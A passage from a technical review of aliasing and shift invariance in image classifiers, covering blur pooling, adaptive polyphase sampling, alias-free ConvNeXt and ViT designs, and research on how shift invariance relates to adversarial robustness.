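Azulay and Weiss give two pieces of experimental evidence that subsampling causes the sensitivity to shifts. They trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of large networks and found that a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions from early layers, but the share rose with depth. Deeper layers differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with and without subsampling. Both reached about 80% accuracy, and the one without subsampling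 was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes it had never seen in training. Removing subsampling takes too much computation for large images, however.

### How blur pooling works

Early networks often used average pooling, which blurs a little, but max pooling gave better accuracy and largely replaced it. Zhang pointed out that designers can have both, by placing a blur between the maximum and the subsampling:

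$$\text{MaxPool}_{k,s} \;\rightarrow\; \text{Subsample}_s \circ \text{Blur}_m \circ \text{Max}_k.$$

The operations run from right to left, and $m$ is the width of the blur kernel. Software can combine the blur and the subsampling into one operation, $\text{BlurPool}_{m,s}$, which computes only the values that the network keeps. For a strided convolution followed by ReLU, the change is

$$\text{ReLU} \circ \text{Conv}_{k,s} \;\rightarrow\; \text{BlurPool}_{m,s} \circ \text{ReLU} \circ \text{Conv}_{k,1}.$$

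The convolution now runs at every position, and the blur comes after ReLU so that it also weakens the high frequencies that ReLU creates. Zhang replaces average pooling with a stronger blur.

Running a stride-two convolution at every position takes four times as much computation. Zhang therefore left the first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet unchanged, because it works on the full-size image. The modified networks still contain one unprotected subsampling step, the one closest to the pixels an attacker controls.

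Zhang illustrates the method with the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Assume that it wraps around at the ends and that the pooling window covers two values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger of this value and the next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred with [1, 2, 1]/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

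Ordinary max pooling keeps the maxima at even positions, which are 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal shifts by one position, it keeps the maxima from the odd positions instead, which are 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the output is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it.

Without the blur, the one-pixel shift raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. The average stays at 0.75 with the blur, which completely removes the alternating pattern. The individual values still differ because the maxima also contain a wave that repeats every four positions. Its frequency of 1/4 is exactly the new Nyquist limit, and the blur only halves its amplitude.

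### Why a short blur only weakens high frequencies

Zhang tested three kernels on ImageNet, with weights [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each scaled to add up to one. For images, the two-dimensional kernel is the product of a vertical and a horizontal copy. The two longer kernels amount to applying the two-wide average two or four times. Since that average multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by $\cos \pi f$, the three kernels multiply it by $\cos \pi f$, $\cos^2 \pi f$ and $\cos^4 \pi f$. The table shows how much of each wave remains:

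| Blur | Frequency 1/8 | 1/4 (new limit) | 3/8 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1]/2 | 92% | 71% | 38% | 0% |
| [1, 2, 1]/4 | 85% | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 | 73% | 25% | 2% | 0% |

An ideal filter would keep all frequencies below 1/4 cycles per pixel and remove the rest, but no short kernel can do this. Apart from a shift, the response of a kernel with $m$ weights is a polynomial of degree $m-1$ in $e^{-2\pi i f}$, so it can be zero at no more than $m-1$ frequencies and cannot be zero across a whole band. The response also changes gradually, so a blur strong enough to suppress frequencies just above the limit also weakens useful detail just below it.

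An attacker could therefore still use the frequencies that get through, but would have to amplify them to offset the blur. A wave of frequency 3/8, for example, would have to be about seven times as large in the feature map to have its original strength after the [1, 2, 1]/4 blur. How hard that is to achieve depends on the layers before the blur.

### What blur pooling improved

Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same class to two randomly shifted versions of an image. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Its last column gives the average error rate on ImageNet-C, a set of images with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, fog and pixelation.

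| Blur | Accuracy | Consistency | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 89.2% | 60.6% |
| [1, 1] | 76.8% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| [1, 2, 1] | 76.8% | 90.9% | 58.4% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 77.0% | 91.3% | 58.1% |

Consistency rose by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers to 101 raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. Even so, the strongest blur removed only about a fifth of the disagreements between shifted images.

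The gain in accuracy surprised Zhang, since a blur discards information. He attributes it to regularisation, meaning that the constraint helps the network generalise. In his CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with blur pooling also learned smoother convolution kernels throughout, which makes the other improvements harder to interpret. For example, the five-wide blur cut the error rate under Gaussian noise from 68.7% to 64.3%, but the smoother kernels may account for some of that reduction.

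Training alone does not seem to favour strong anti-aliasing. When Zhang made the blur kernels in a CIFAR-10 network trainable, accuracy held steady but consistency fell, from 98.0% to 97.5% with the three-wide kernel and from 98.4% to 97.3% with the five-wide kernel. This gives reason to doubt that the learned kernels in strided convolutions will block high frequencies on their own.

Zhang also tested an attacker who chooses the shift. A classification counted as correct only if the network was right at every position the attacker could choose, which meant 25 positions for shifts of up to two pixels and all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image in the hardest case. Stronger blurs gave higher accuracy under this attack. A network with a seven-wide blur, trained without shifted images, did better than an ordinary network trained with them. Zhang left noise-adding attacks for future work, and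 Grabinski and colleagues later found that blur pooling did not prevent the collapse of FGSM training.

### Nonlinearities and unusual images

In a revised version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks that use a blur filter of width five. In the black-background test, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions, not much below the 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks. They attribute this to the nonlinear layers that follow each blur.

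Their example is a signal with a single 1 among zeros. Blurring it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0. If the 1 starts one position earlier, the result is 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, as they should. Now suppose the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU. The output is all zeros for the original signal but contains a 1 for the shifted one. (Azulay and Weiss print a 6 there, which makes no difference to the argument.)

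A perfect low-pass filter has the same problem. It turns the single 1 into a smooth bump whose samples are either a lone 1 or two values of about 0.64 with smaller ripples around them, depending on where the grid falls. A ReLU with a threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the lone 1 but zeroes every sample in the other case. The samples describe the whole bump, but ReLU acts on each one separately, so it can zero them all even when the peak between them is above the threshold. Applying ReLU after subsampling gives the same result as applying it to the full-size map, where it creates new high frequencies, and then subsampling. Aliasing can therefore return after a blur even if the network never shrinks the map again.

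The example shows that blurring cannot guarantee invariance, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining 15% comes from nonlinearities. Some of the aliasing probably gets through the short blur, or enters at the first strided convolution if that layer has no blur.

Sensitivity to shifts also depends strongly on the image. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each image was by comparing its ResNet-50 features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. In ordinary networks, shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. With blur pooling, the rate still reached 20%. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame, so networks can learn to tolerate shifts in such pictures but not in general. Training on shifted and resized CIFAR-10 images helped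 mainly within the range of changes used in training.

### Adaptive and wavelet versions

Too much blur can remove details that a network needs to tell classes apart (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026, *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*). To avoid this, *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses a different blur kernel for each position and each group of feature maps. A small extra layer predicts the kernel weights, and a softmax function makes them positive and sum to one. This prevents any single kernel from amplifying a frequency, but a kernel with nearly all its weight at the centre will barely blur.

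A 101-layer ResNet reached 79.0% accuracy with the adaptive three-by-three blur, 78.4% with a fixed blur and 77.7% with no blur. Its consistency under shifts was 91.8%, 91.6% and 90.6%, respectively. Adapting the blur thus improved accuracy more than shift invariance, adding 0.6 points of accuracy and 0.2 points of consistency over the fixed blur.

*WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces downsampling with a wavelet transform, which splits a feature map into four half-size maps. The network keeps the map that holds the coarse structure and discards the three that hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Li and colleagues criticise Zhang's kernels as lacking theoretical justification, but some of their own differ from Zhang's only by a constant factor. Their Haar wavelet amounts to two-by-two average pooling, and their Cohen(2,2) wavelet uses the weights [1, 2, 1]. The main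 difference is that the wavelet step replaces max pooling entirely, whereas Zhang's blur is applied after the maximum.

They also tested six adversarial attacks. Under PGD, the Cohen(2,2) wavelet raised a 101-layer ResNet's accuracy from 53.9% to 58.3%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they generated the attacked images against a different network, Inception V3. The attack was also mild, since the ResNet without the wavelet still classified more than half of the images correctly. About one point of the 4.4-point gain matches the improvement on clean images.

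Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, address the problem of nonlinearities. They found relatively more high-frequency content in deeper feature maps, so they use a three-by-three Gaussian blur whose learned standard deviation must increase with depth. In such a small kernel, a larger standard deviation does not always filter better. The deepest layer's standard deviation starts at 2.5, which makes the kernel close to a plain average of nine values. That kernel lets through about 30% of a pattern alternating along one axis, while the [1, 2, 1] blur removes the pattern completely.

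They also replace ReLU with a function that levels off:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 0, & x \le 0 \\ x, & 0 < x < \alpha \\ \alpha + \alpha \sin\left(\ln \frac{x}{\alpha}\right), & \alpha \le x \le \alpha e^{\pi/2} \\ 2\alpha, & x > \alpha e^{\pi/2} \end{cases}$$

The network learns $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 9$, an input of 10 becomes 9.95 and anything above about 43.3 becomes 18. The function treats each value separately, so it limits how large values become, not how quickly they vary across positions. It also keeps ReLU's sharp corner at zero, which creates high frequencies. Hossain and colleagues' description of it as a built-in low-pass filter is therefore misleading.

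Combining the depth-adaptive blur with the new activation nevertheless raised a 101-layer ResNet's consistency from 90.0% to 94.1%. The blur with ordinary ReLU reached only 91.2%, about the same as the 91.3% measured for Zhang's fixed blur, and the new activation with ordinary max pooling reached only 89.1%.

Their abstract mentions $L_p$-bounded adversarial attacks, but the three attacks they report all move the image instead of adding noise to it:

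| Attack | Original accuracy | Modified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| Gradient search, up to 25 pixels | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Exhaustive search, up to 5 pixels | 61.5% | 65.1% |
| Worst of 10 random shifts, up to 25 pixels | 73.4% | 74.7% |

The modified network was more accurate than the original under every attack, but it also lost more accuracy to each one. Exhaustive search lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points, compared with 15.9 for the original, and gradient search lowered it by 5.2 points, compared with 2.6. Its advantage under attack therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean images.

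## Exactly shift-invariant networks and their robustness

Blur pooling reduces the effect of a shift on a network's output, and later designs eliminate it for certain kinds of shift. There is little evidence so far that full shift invariance also protects a network from small norm-bounded perturbations. The main experiments on these networks involve attacks that move the image rather than add faint noise, and one theoretical result suggests that shift invariance can make such noise more effective.

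The strict guarantees apply only to circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge of the image reappear at the opposite edge. The networks therefore use circular padding, so a kernel that extends past one edge uses values from the opposite edge.

### Choosing the sampling grid by its energy

A stride-two layer always uses the same one of four possible sampling grids, so a one-pixel shift changes which values it keeps. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solve this by letting the content determine the grid. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), computes all four candidate outputs $y_{00}, y_{01}, y_{10}, y_{11}$, known in signal processing as polyphase components. It keeps the one with the most energy, meaning the largest sum of squared values:

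$$y_{\text{APS}} = y_{i^*j^*}, \qquad (i^*, j^*) = \arg\max_{i,j} \|y_{ij}\|_2.$$

The layer sums the energy of each candidate over all feature maps and uses the same grid for every map. A circular shift reorders the four candidates and may displace the values within them, but it leaves their energies unchanged. APS therefore selects the same values before and after the shift. ReLU can undo the benefit of a blur but not that of APS, because it receives exactly the same values, possibly displaced. Averaging over all positions at the end of the network removes the displacement.

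The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with random circular shifts of up to 32 pixels.

| Downsampling | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.39% | 64.88% |
| Five-wide blur | 87.88% | 66.85% |
| APS | 100% | 67.05% |
| APS and five-wide blur | 99.98% | 67.52% |

The shortfall in the last row comes from ten of the 50,000 images, for which two candidates had equal energy. The invariance is built into the design, so even an untrained network has it, and it holds for unusual images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned CIFAR-10 images upside down, consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% with the five-wide blur but stayed at 100% with APS. The advantage shrinks when the shift is not circular. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, APS and the five-wide blur both reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10, against 90.8% for ordinary downsampling.

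APS does not remove aliasing. In the earlier example of a flat signal of brightness $c$ with an alternating pattern of size $\varepsilon$, ordinary subsampling returns $c+\varepsilon$ or $c-\varepsilon$, depending on where the pattern starts. If $c$ is positive, the raised samples have more energy, so APS always returns $c+\varepsilon$. The output no longer depends on the pattern's position but is still wrong by $\varepsilon$, so shift invariance does not guarantee freedom from aliasing. Chaman and Dokmanić acknowledge that aliased components remain in the output, so they suggest combining APS with a slight blur.

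A network can be made shift-invariant without changing its layers or reducing their aliasing. Shifman and Weiss score every possible crop of an image and pass only the highest-scoring crop to the network. The score can be almost arbitrary, such as the crop's product with a fixed random filter, as long as it depends only on the crop's pixels. A shifted image contains mostly the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest. For circular whole-pixel shifts, the method is completely invariant. For realistic one-pixel shifts, it raised the share of images on which no shift could change DINOv2's prediction from 93.5% to 98.8%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

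APS might also give attackers a new way to exploit added noise. If two candidates have nearly equal energy, a very small perturbation could change which one APS selects and so replace every value in the feature map. Chaman and Dokmanić's experiments concern shifts, so they do not show how often an attacker could exploit this.

### Removing aliasing from a whole network

A moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, the pixels have new values that may not appear in any of the original candidates, so the guarantee for APS no longer holds.

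Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, built a network that is invariant to fractional shifts too. A fractional shift moves the continuous signal that the pixels determine under the sampling theorem, then resamples it. Convolution is equivariant to these shifts, and so is downsampling if an ideal low-pass filter comes first. Michaeli and colleagues implement the filter by taking the Fourier transform of the feature map, setting all frequencies at or above the new Nyquist limit to zero, and transforming back.

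Activation functions are harder to fix. The high frequencies that ReLU creates have no upper limit, so some of them will alias on any finite grid. Squaring a signal, by contrast, at most doubles its highest frequency. Michaeli and colleagues therefore replace the activation with a polynomial, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$, and learn its coefficients separately for each feature map. In general, a polynomial of degree $d$ requires four steps:

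1. Enlarge the map by a factor of $(d+1)/2$.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the original map's limit.
4. Shrink the map to its original size.

For $d=2$ the factor is 1.5. The original map has frequencies up to 1/2 cycle per sample, which become at most 1/3 on the larger grid. Squaring extends the range to 2/3. Frequencies between 1/2 and 2/3 then alias to between 1/3 and 1/2, and the filter removes that band.

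They started from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and also had to replace its normalisation layers, which rescale each position by a different amount, with layers that use one scale for the whole map. The first downsampling layer was another problem, since an ideal filter there acts almost directly on the image. Adding the filters lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 79.0%. Inserting an activation before the first filter brought it back to 81.5%, presumably because a nonlinearity can carry information from high frequencies to low ones before the filter removes the high ones.

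An attacker can use the same route. Squaring a wave of amplitude $a$ gives a constant $a^2/2$ plus a wave at twice the frequency. If a perturbation raises the amplitude to $a+\varepsilon$, the constant changes by about $a\varepsilon$, and no low-pass filter removes a constant. A network without aliasing can therefore still respond to fine patterns.

### Attackers who move the image

In attacks called adversarial translations, such as Zhang's, the attacker chooses the shift. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that gradient-based methods cannot reliably find the worst shift, though they can reliably find the worst norm-bounded perturbation. Michaeli and colleagues instead tried every shift on a grid and, like Zhang, required the network to be right on all of them. Their whole-pixel and half-pixel grids extended to about 31 pixels in each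 direction. Their finest grid covered fractional shifts of up to one pixel, with denominators up to 12.

| Network | No shift | Whole pixels | Half pixels | Finer fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

APS was better than ordinary downsampling on the half-pixel grid but worse on the finest one. Half-pixel shifts that differ by whole pixels are equivalent for the APS network, so the attacker has only four distinct images to try, compared with many more on the finest grid. The alias-free network loses no accuracy on any grid because it is guaranteed to be shift-invariant on all of them.

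This guarantee lowers accuracy on unshifted images by 1.1 points. Training took 418 hours instead of 84 on the same eight processors, and classifying an image took more than six times as long. The guarantee also fails for realistic camera movements, which bring new pixels into view. Even so, when the attacker could move the crop by up to ten pixels, the alias-free network was 2.9 points more accurate than ConvNeXt and 2 points more accurate than the APS version. Shifman and Weiss found that moving the crop by one pixel could change the alias-free network's classification of 2.7% of images, less than half DINOv2's rate. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figure was 12.3%, also below DINOv2's.

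*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies similar ideas to vision transformers. A standard transformer uses attention to compare every image patch with every other patch, and even a small shift changes what each patch contains. The alias-free design compares feature channels instead. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the total stays the same. (In the Fourier transform, the shift multiplies both channels by the same phase factor, which cancels.) The network uses these totals to mix its channels in the same way at every position, so the output moves with the image.

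Cutting an image into 16-pixel patches amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. Avoiding aliasing in a single step that large would require a filter that removes almost all fine detail. The network therefore shrinks the image in several smaller steps, with a filter before each one.

Polynomial activations lowered the smallest network's accuracy here from 70.4% to 65.8%. The final design keeps GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and applies it on an enlarged feature map before filtering. This leaves a little aliasing, so the network is only approximately invariant. The smaller version's prediction stayed the same after 99.2% of whole-pixel shifts and 98.7% of half-pixel shifts.

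The next table shows its accuracy under adversarial translations. The whole-pixel attack used shifts of up to six pixels, and the half-pixel attack used shifts of up to three.

| Network | No shift | Whole pixels | Half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Smaller, APS | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Smaller, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Larger transformer | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
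| Larger, APS | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Larger, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free transformers lost almost no accuracy on unshifted ImageNet images, and they avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss that the attack caused in the ordinary ones. However, they were slow to train. The larger one took 487 hours, about seven times as long as the original.

### Why shift invariance can make noise more effective

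None of these results concerns small changes to pixel values. For those, Ge, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that shift invariance can do harm. Their argument begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of an image's $d$ pixels by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the classifier must assign every circular shift of an image to the same class. Write $x^s$ for the image $x$ shifted by $s$, and let

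$$m(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i,$$

which is the mean brightness multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. Over all $d$ shifts, every weight meets every pixel exactly once, so the average score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w^\top x^s = m(w)\,m(x).$$

Now take an image $a$ from the class with the higher scores and an image $b$ from the other class. The lowest score among the shifts of $a$ cannot exceed their average, and the highest among the shifts of $b$ cannot be below theirs. If $w$ has length one and $a$ is the brighter image, then

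$$\min_s w^\top a^s - \max_s w^\top b^s \;\le\; m(w)\,\bigl(m(a)-m(b)\bigr) \;\le\; m(a)-m(b).$$

The last step holds because $m(w)$ is at most one. It equals one only when all the weights are equal, so the best shift-invariant linear classifier compares only mean brightness.

Ge and colleagues apply this to two images, each with a single dot on a grey background of value 0. The dot is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. A classifier that doesn't have to be shift-invariant can use only the dot's pixel, which gives a margin (the gap between the two classes) of 2. For a shift-invariant classifier, $m$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the first image and $-1/\sqrt{d}$ for the second, so the margin is $2/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.0625 for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

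The decision boundary lies halfway between the classes, so an $L_2$ attacker must move the image a distance of 1 in the first case but only about 0.03 in the second. In the second case, the attacker can subtract 1/1,024 from every pixel of the image with the white dot, which brings its total brightness to zero. For an $L_\infty$ attacker, the required change falls further, from 1 to 1/1,024. An invariant classifier has to add up evidence from every position, so the attacker can use every pixel.

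This is the sum of many tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described, not aliasing. The classifier does not subsample, and the perturbation is a uniform change in brightness, which a blur leaves unchanged. Anti-aliasing would therefore not protect against it.

To extend the result to neural networks, Ge and colleagues use the fact that, under certain conditions, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to kernel regression. This method makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity, $k$, between a new image and the training images. When the only training images are $x$ and $-x$, it assigns a new image $z$ to the first class if $k(z,x)$ is greater than $k(z,-x)$. In a two-layer fully connected network, where every unit sees every pixel, the difference simplifies to $2z^\top x$. The network compares $z$ with the dot pixel by pixel. In a two-layer convolutional network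 that ends by averaging over positions, the kernel compares every patch of $z$ with every patch of $x$. Adding up all these comparisons gives

$$k(z,x) - k(z,-x) \;\propto\; \Bigl(\sum_i z_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i x_i\Bigr),$$

so only total brightness matters, just as for the linear classifier. Ordinary trained networks behaved as predicted. An attacker needed an $L_2$ change of about 1 to fool the fully connected network, but only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to fool the convolutional one.

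### Whether real networks show the same effect

Real images differ in much more than brightness, so Ge and colleagues also compared networks on standard datasets. They attacked the networks with ten-step PGD from one random start, under both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), fully connected and shift-invariant convolutional networks had similar clean accuracy, but the fully connected ones were more robust, especially under large budgets. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but were less accurate under strong attacks.

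They compared robustness with consistency under shifts for larger networks. They plot robust accuracy as curves without giving exact figures, but in each comparison below, the less consistent networks were more robust.

| Dataset | Less consistent | More consistent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (34.8%), fully connected network (29.2%) | ResNets (above 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78.1%) | Other convolutional networks (above 85%) |
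| ImageNet, after pretraining on a larger set | Two vision transformers (83.5%, 78.1%) | Two ResNets (87.2%, 88.3%) |

These comparisons are weak evidence that invariance is the cause, because the networks also differ in depth, kernel size, normalisation and clean accuracy. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is less invariant largely because it ends in fully connected layers instead of an average over positions. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* found that replacing such layers with averaging reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. AlexNet's low consistency is therefore a poor measure of how much it aliases. The attack, a short run of PGD, was also fairly weak and can't rule out gradient masking, which might differ between designs.

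The best-controlled experiment used MNIST and varied only the amount of circular padding. Each network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 kernels of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the images. Without padding, each kernel fits in only one position, so the network is effectively fully connected. More padding lets the kernels slide further. Consistency was 18% with no padding, 38% with 20 pixels, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28, and the more consistent networks were less robust. This is much better evidence that invariance affects robustness, although it comes from very shallow networks on simple images.

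The effect also depends on the data and can reverse. Ge and colleagues generated signals with 2,000 values and measured the average $L_2$ change needed to fool each kind of network. One dataset contained random vectors at right angles to each other. The other contained sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other.

| Data | Parameter $n$ | Fully connected | Convolutional |
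|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

Here $n$ is the number of random vectors per class or the highest wave frequency. The shifts of a random vector spread over all 2,000 dimensions, so a shift-invariant network must treat a much larger set of signals as one class. Shifting a wave only produces a different mixture of the same sine and cosine. The wave results also show how far real networks can depart from the linear theorem. The waves all have a mean of zero, so no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the classes, yet the nonlinear convolutional network was the more robust of the two networks.

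Ge and colleagues then widened the margin by giving all the signals in a class a shared component and increasing its size. With $n=200$, the change needed to fool a fully connected network rose from 0.060 to 0.170, close to the 0.181 for $n=50$. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness by narrowing the margin, not simply by adding dimensions.

Other work finds a similar conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to small $L_\infty$ changes and robustness to small rotations and translations are nearly incompatible in a simple two-class task. One strong feature in this task resists small $L_\infty$ changes, but an attacker can move it to any of several positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction). A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on many weaker features, but it is then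 more vulnerable to $L_\infty$ changes. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) also proves a quantitative trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. In its experiments, adversarial training with larger pixel changes made networks progressively less robust to spatial changes. Kamath and colleagues still improved both kinds of robustness by making the training perturbations gradually harder.

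These results don't establish how anti-aliasing affects robustness, because Ge and colleagues tested neither blur-pooled nor polyphase networks. Michaeli and colleagues later cited Ge and colleagues' result in a single sentence but reported only translation attacks, as does *Alias-Free ViT*. A more direct test would attack ordinary, APS and alias-free versions of one network with the same norm-bounded perturbations. The APS version would be especially informative because it adds exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts without removing aliasing. Its abrupt choice of grid could make gradients misleading, so the test would need attacks like Square Attack that use only the network's outputs.

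## Measured aliasing in standard and adversarially trained networks

Measurements inside trained networks show that strided layers mostly do not learn to remove high frequencies before subsampling. They also show that adversarially trained networks alias less than standard ones, but it is much harder to tell whether this helps make them robust.

### Whether networks learn to prevent aliasing

*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) tested networks on a task that aliasing should make difficult. Each 32-by-32 image contained a horizontal wave multiplied by a vertical one, with random phases and some noise, and the network had to identify which of 400 frequency pairs the image contained. Each halving of resolution makes groups of four frequencies indistinguishable within a feature map. Even so, ResNets with two downsampling steps did better than fully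 connected networks, which do not subsample. As the noise increased, adding feature maps to each layer improved accuracy, while adding layers did not help and sometimes hurt.

Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the network recovers the lost information by combining feature maps. To see how this could work, suppose a stride-two layer has two kernels, one that copies the value at each even position and one that copies the value just after it. Each resulting map aliases, but together they contain every sample of the layer's input. The waves of frequency 1/8 and 3/8 from the earlier example are identical in the first map but have opposite signs in the second, so a later layer can tell them apart.

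The trained networks seem to have done something similar. A 20-layer ResNet identified 99.2% of the frequency pairs correctly, although more than half of the frequency components in its downsampled maps aliased.

For their second experiment, Ribeiro and Schön examined a 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, which downsamples at seven points. For each frequency on the smaller grid, they checked which of the four folded frequencies contributed significantly, meaning by more than a tenth of the largest value in the downsampled spectrum. This gave four categories:

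| Category | Significant contributions |
|---|---|
| No pass | None |
| Non-aliased | Only the low frequency that belongs there |
| Aliased | Only one of the higher frequencies |
| Aliased-tangled | Two or more of the four |

About half of the components aliased, most of them in the tangled category, and the share was highest in the final layers. (The written definition identifies the low frequencies with the first quarter of the transform, which leaves out the negative ones. Code that followed it literally would mix up the two middle categories, but the tangled category would stay the same.)

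The amount of aliasing was almost the same for images the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the network with 100 steps of PGD, the aliased share rose only slightly. They concluded that aliasing did not appear to be the main weakness the attack exploited.

This is evidence against a simple link between aliasing and errors, but it does not rule out that attacks use aliasing. The method counts the components that alias but does not measure their values. Half of the components already alias, so an attacker could change their values without moving any across the threshold. A better test would measure how much of an attack's change to a downsampled map comes from the folded frequencies.

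### A measure of the aliased signal

Grabinski measures the strength of the aliased signal directly. The method runs a strided convolution twice on the same input, once with its stride of two and once with a stride of one. The stride-one run gives a $2N$ by $2N$ map, which still contains the frequencies that a stride of two would fold.

Let $V$ be the Fourier transform of the strided output and $U$ that of the unstrided output, each divided by the number of values in its map. Keeping only the low frequencies of $U$ gives an $N$-by-$N$ spectrum $C$, which is what an ideal low-pass filter followed by subsampling would have produced. The aliasing measure is the $L_1$ distance between the two small spectra, averaged over $K$ feature maps:

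$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{k,l}\bigl|C_i[k,l]-V_i[k,l]\bigr|.$$

With this scaling, the folding identity makes each value of $V$ the sum of four values of $U$, one from a low frequency and three from higher frequencies. Subtracting $C$ removes the low-frequency value, so the measure adds up exactly the folded part of the signal.

For eight samples of a one-dimensional wave with frequency 3/8 and amplitude 1, the strided spectrum is 0.5 at indices 1 and 3, while the cropped spectrum is zero, so the measure is 1. For a wave with frequency 1/8, the two spectra are the same and the measure is 0.

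If the faster wave has an amplitude of 2, however, the measure is also 2. The measure therefore depends on the size of the activations as well as their frequencies, which is a serious problem when comparing networks. In both architectures that Grabinski compares, a normalisation layer follows the strided convolution on the main path and rescales its output. Doubling that convolution's weights would double the measured aliasing there but hardly change the network's predictions.

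Dividing by the total signal avoids this. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, define an aliasing ratio as the power above the new Nyquist limit divided by the total power. The ratio is 1 for the faster wave whatever its amplitude. They found that both convolutional networks and a transformer labelled an image's pixels less accurately when its feature maps had a higher ratio. This may be because images full of fine detail are harder to label. The result also concerns unmodified images, so it provides little evidence about attacks. But applying the ratio to standard and robust networks would show whether they differ in frequency content or only in scale.

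Grabinski acknowledges two further limits. The sharp cut used to produce the reference $C$ can introduce ripples. The Fourier transform also treats a feature map as if it repeated, so a mismatch between opposite edges spreads energy across many frequencies, and a smooth map could register some aliasing. These errors may matter on CIFAR-10, where the maps are small.

### Standard and robust networks compared

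Grabinski applied the measure to adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of such models, and to standard networks of the same two designs: WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers with many feature maps each, and the smaller PreAct-ResNet-18. All were trained on CIFAR-10. Grabinski calls each group of blocks in these designs a layer. At the start of some of these groups, the network downsamples both on its main path and on a shortcut that bypasses the main convolutions.

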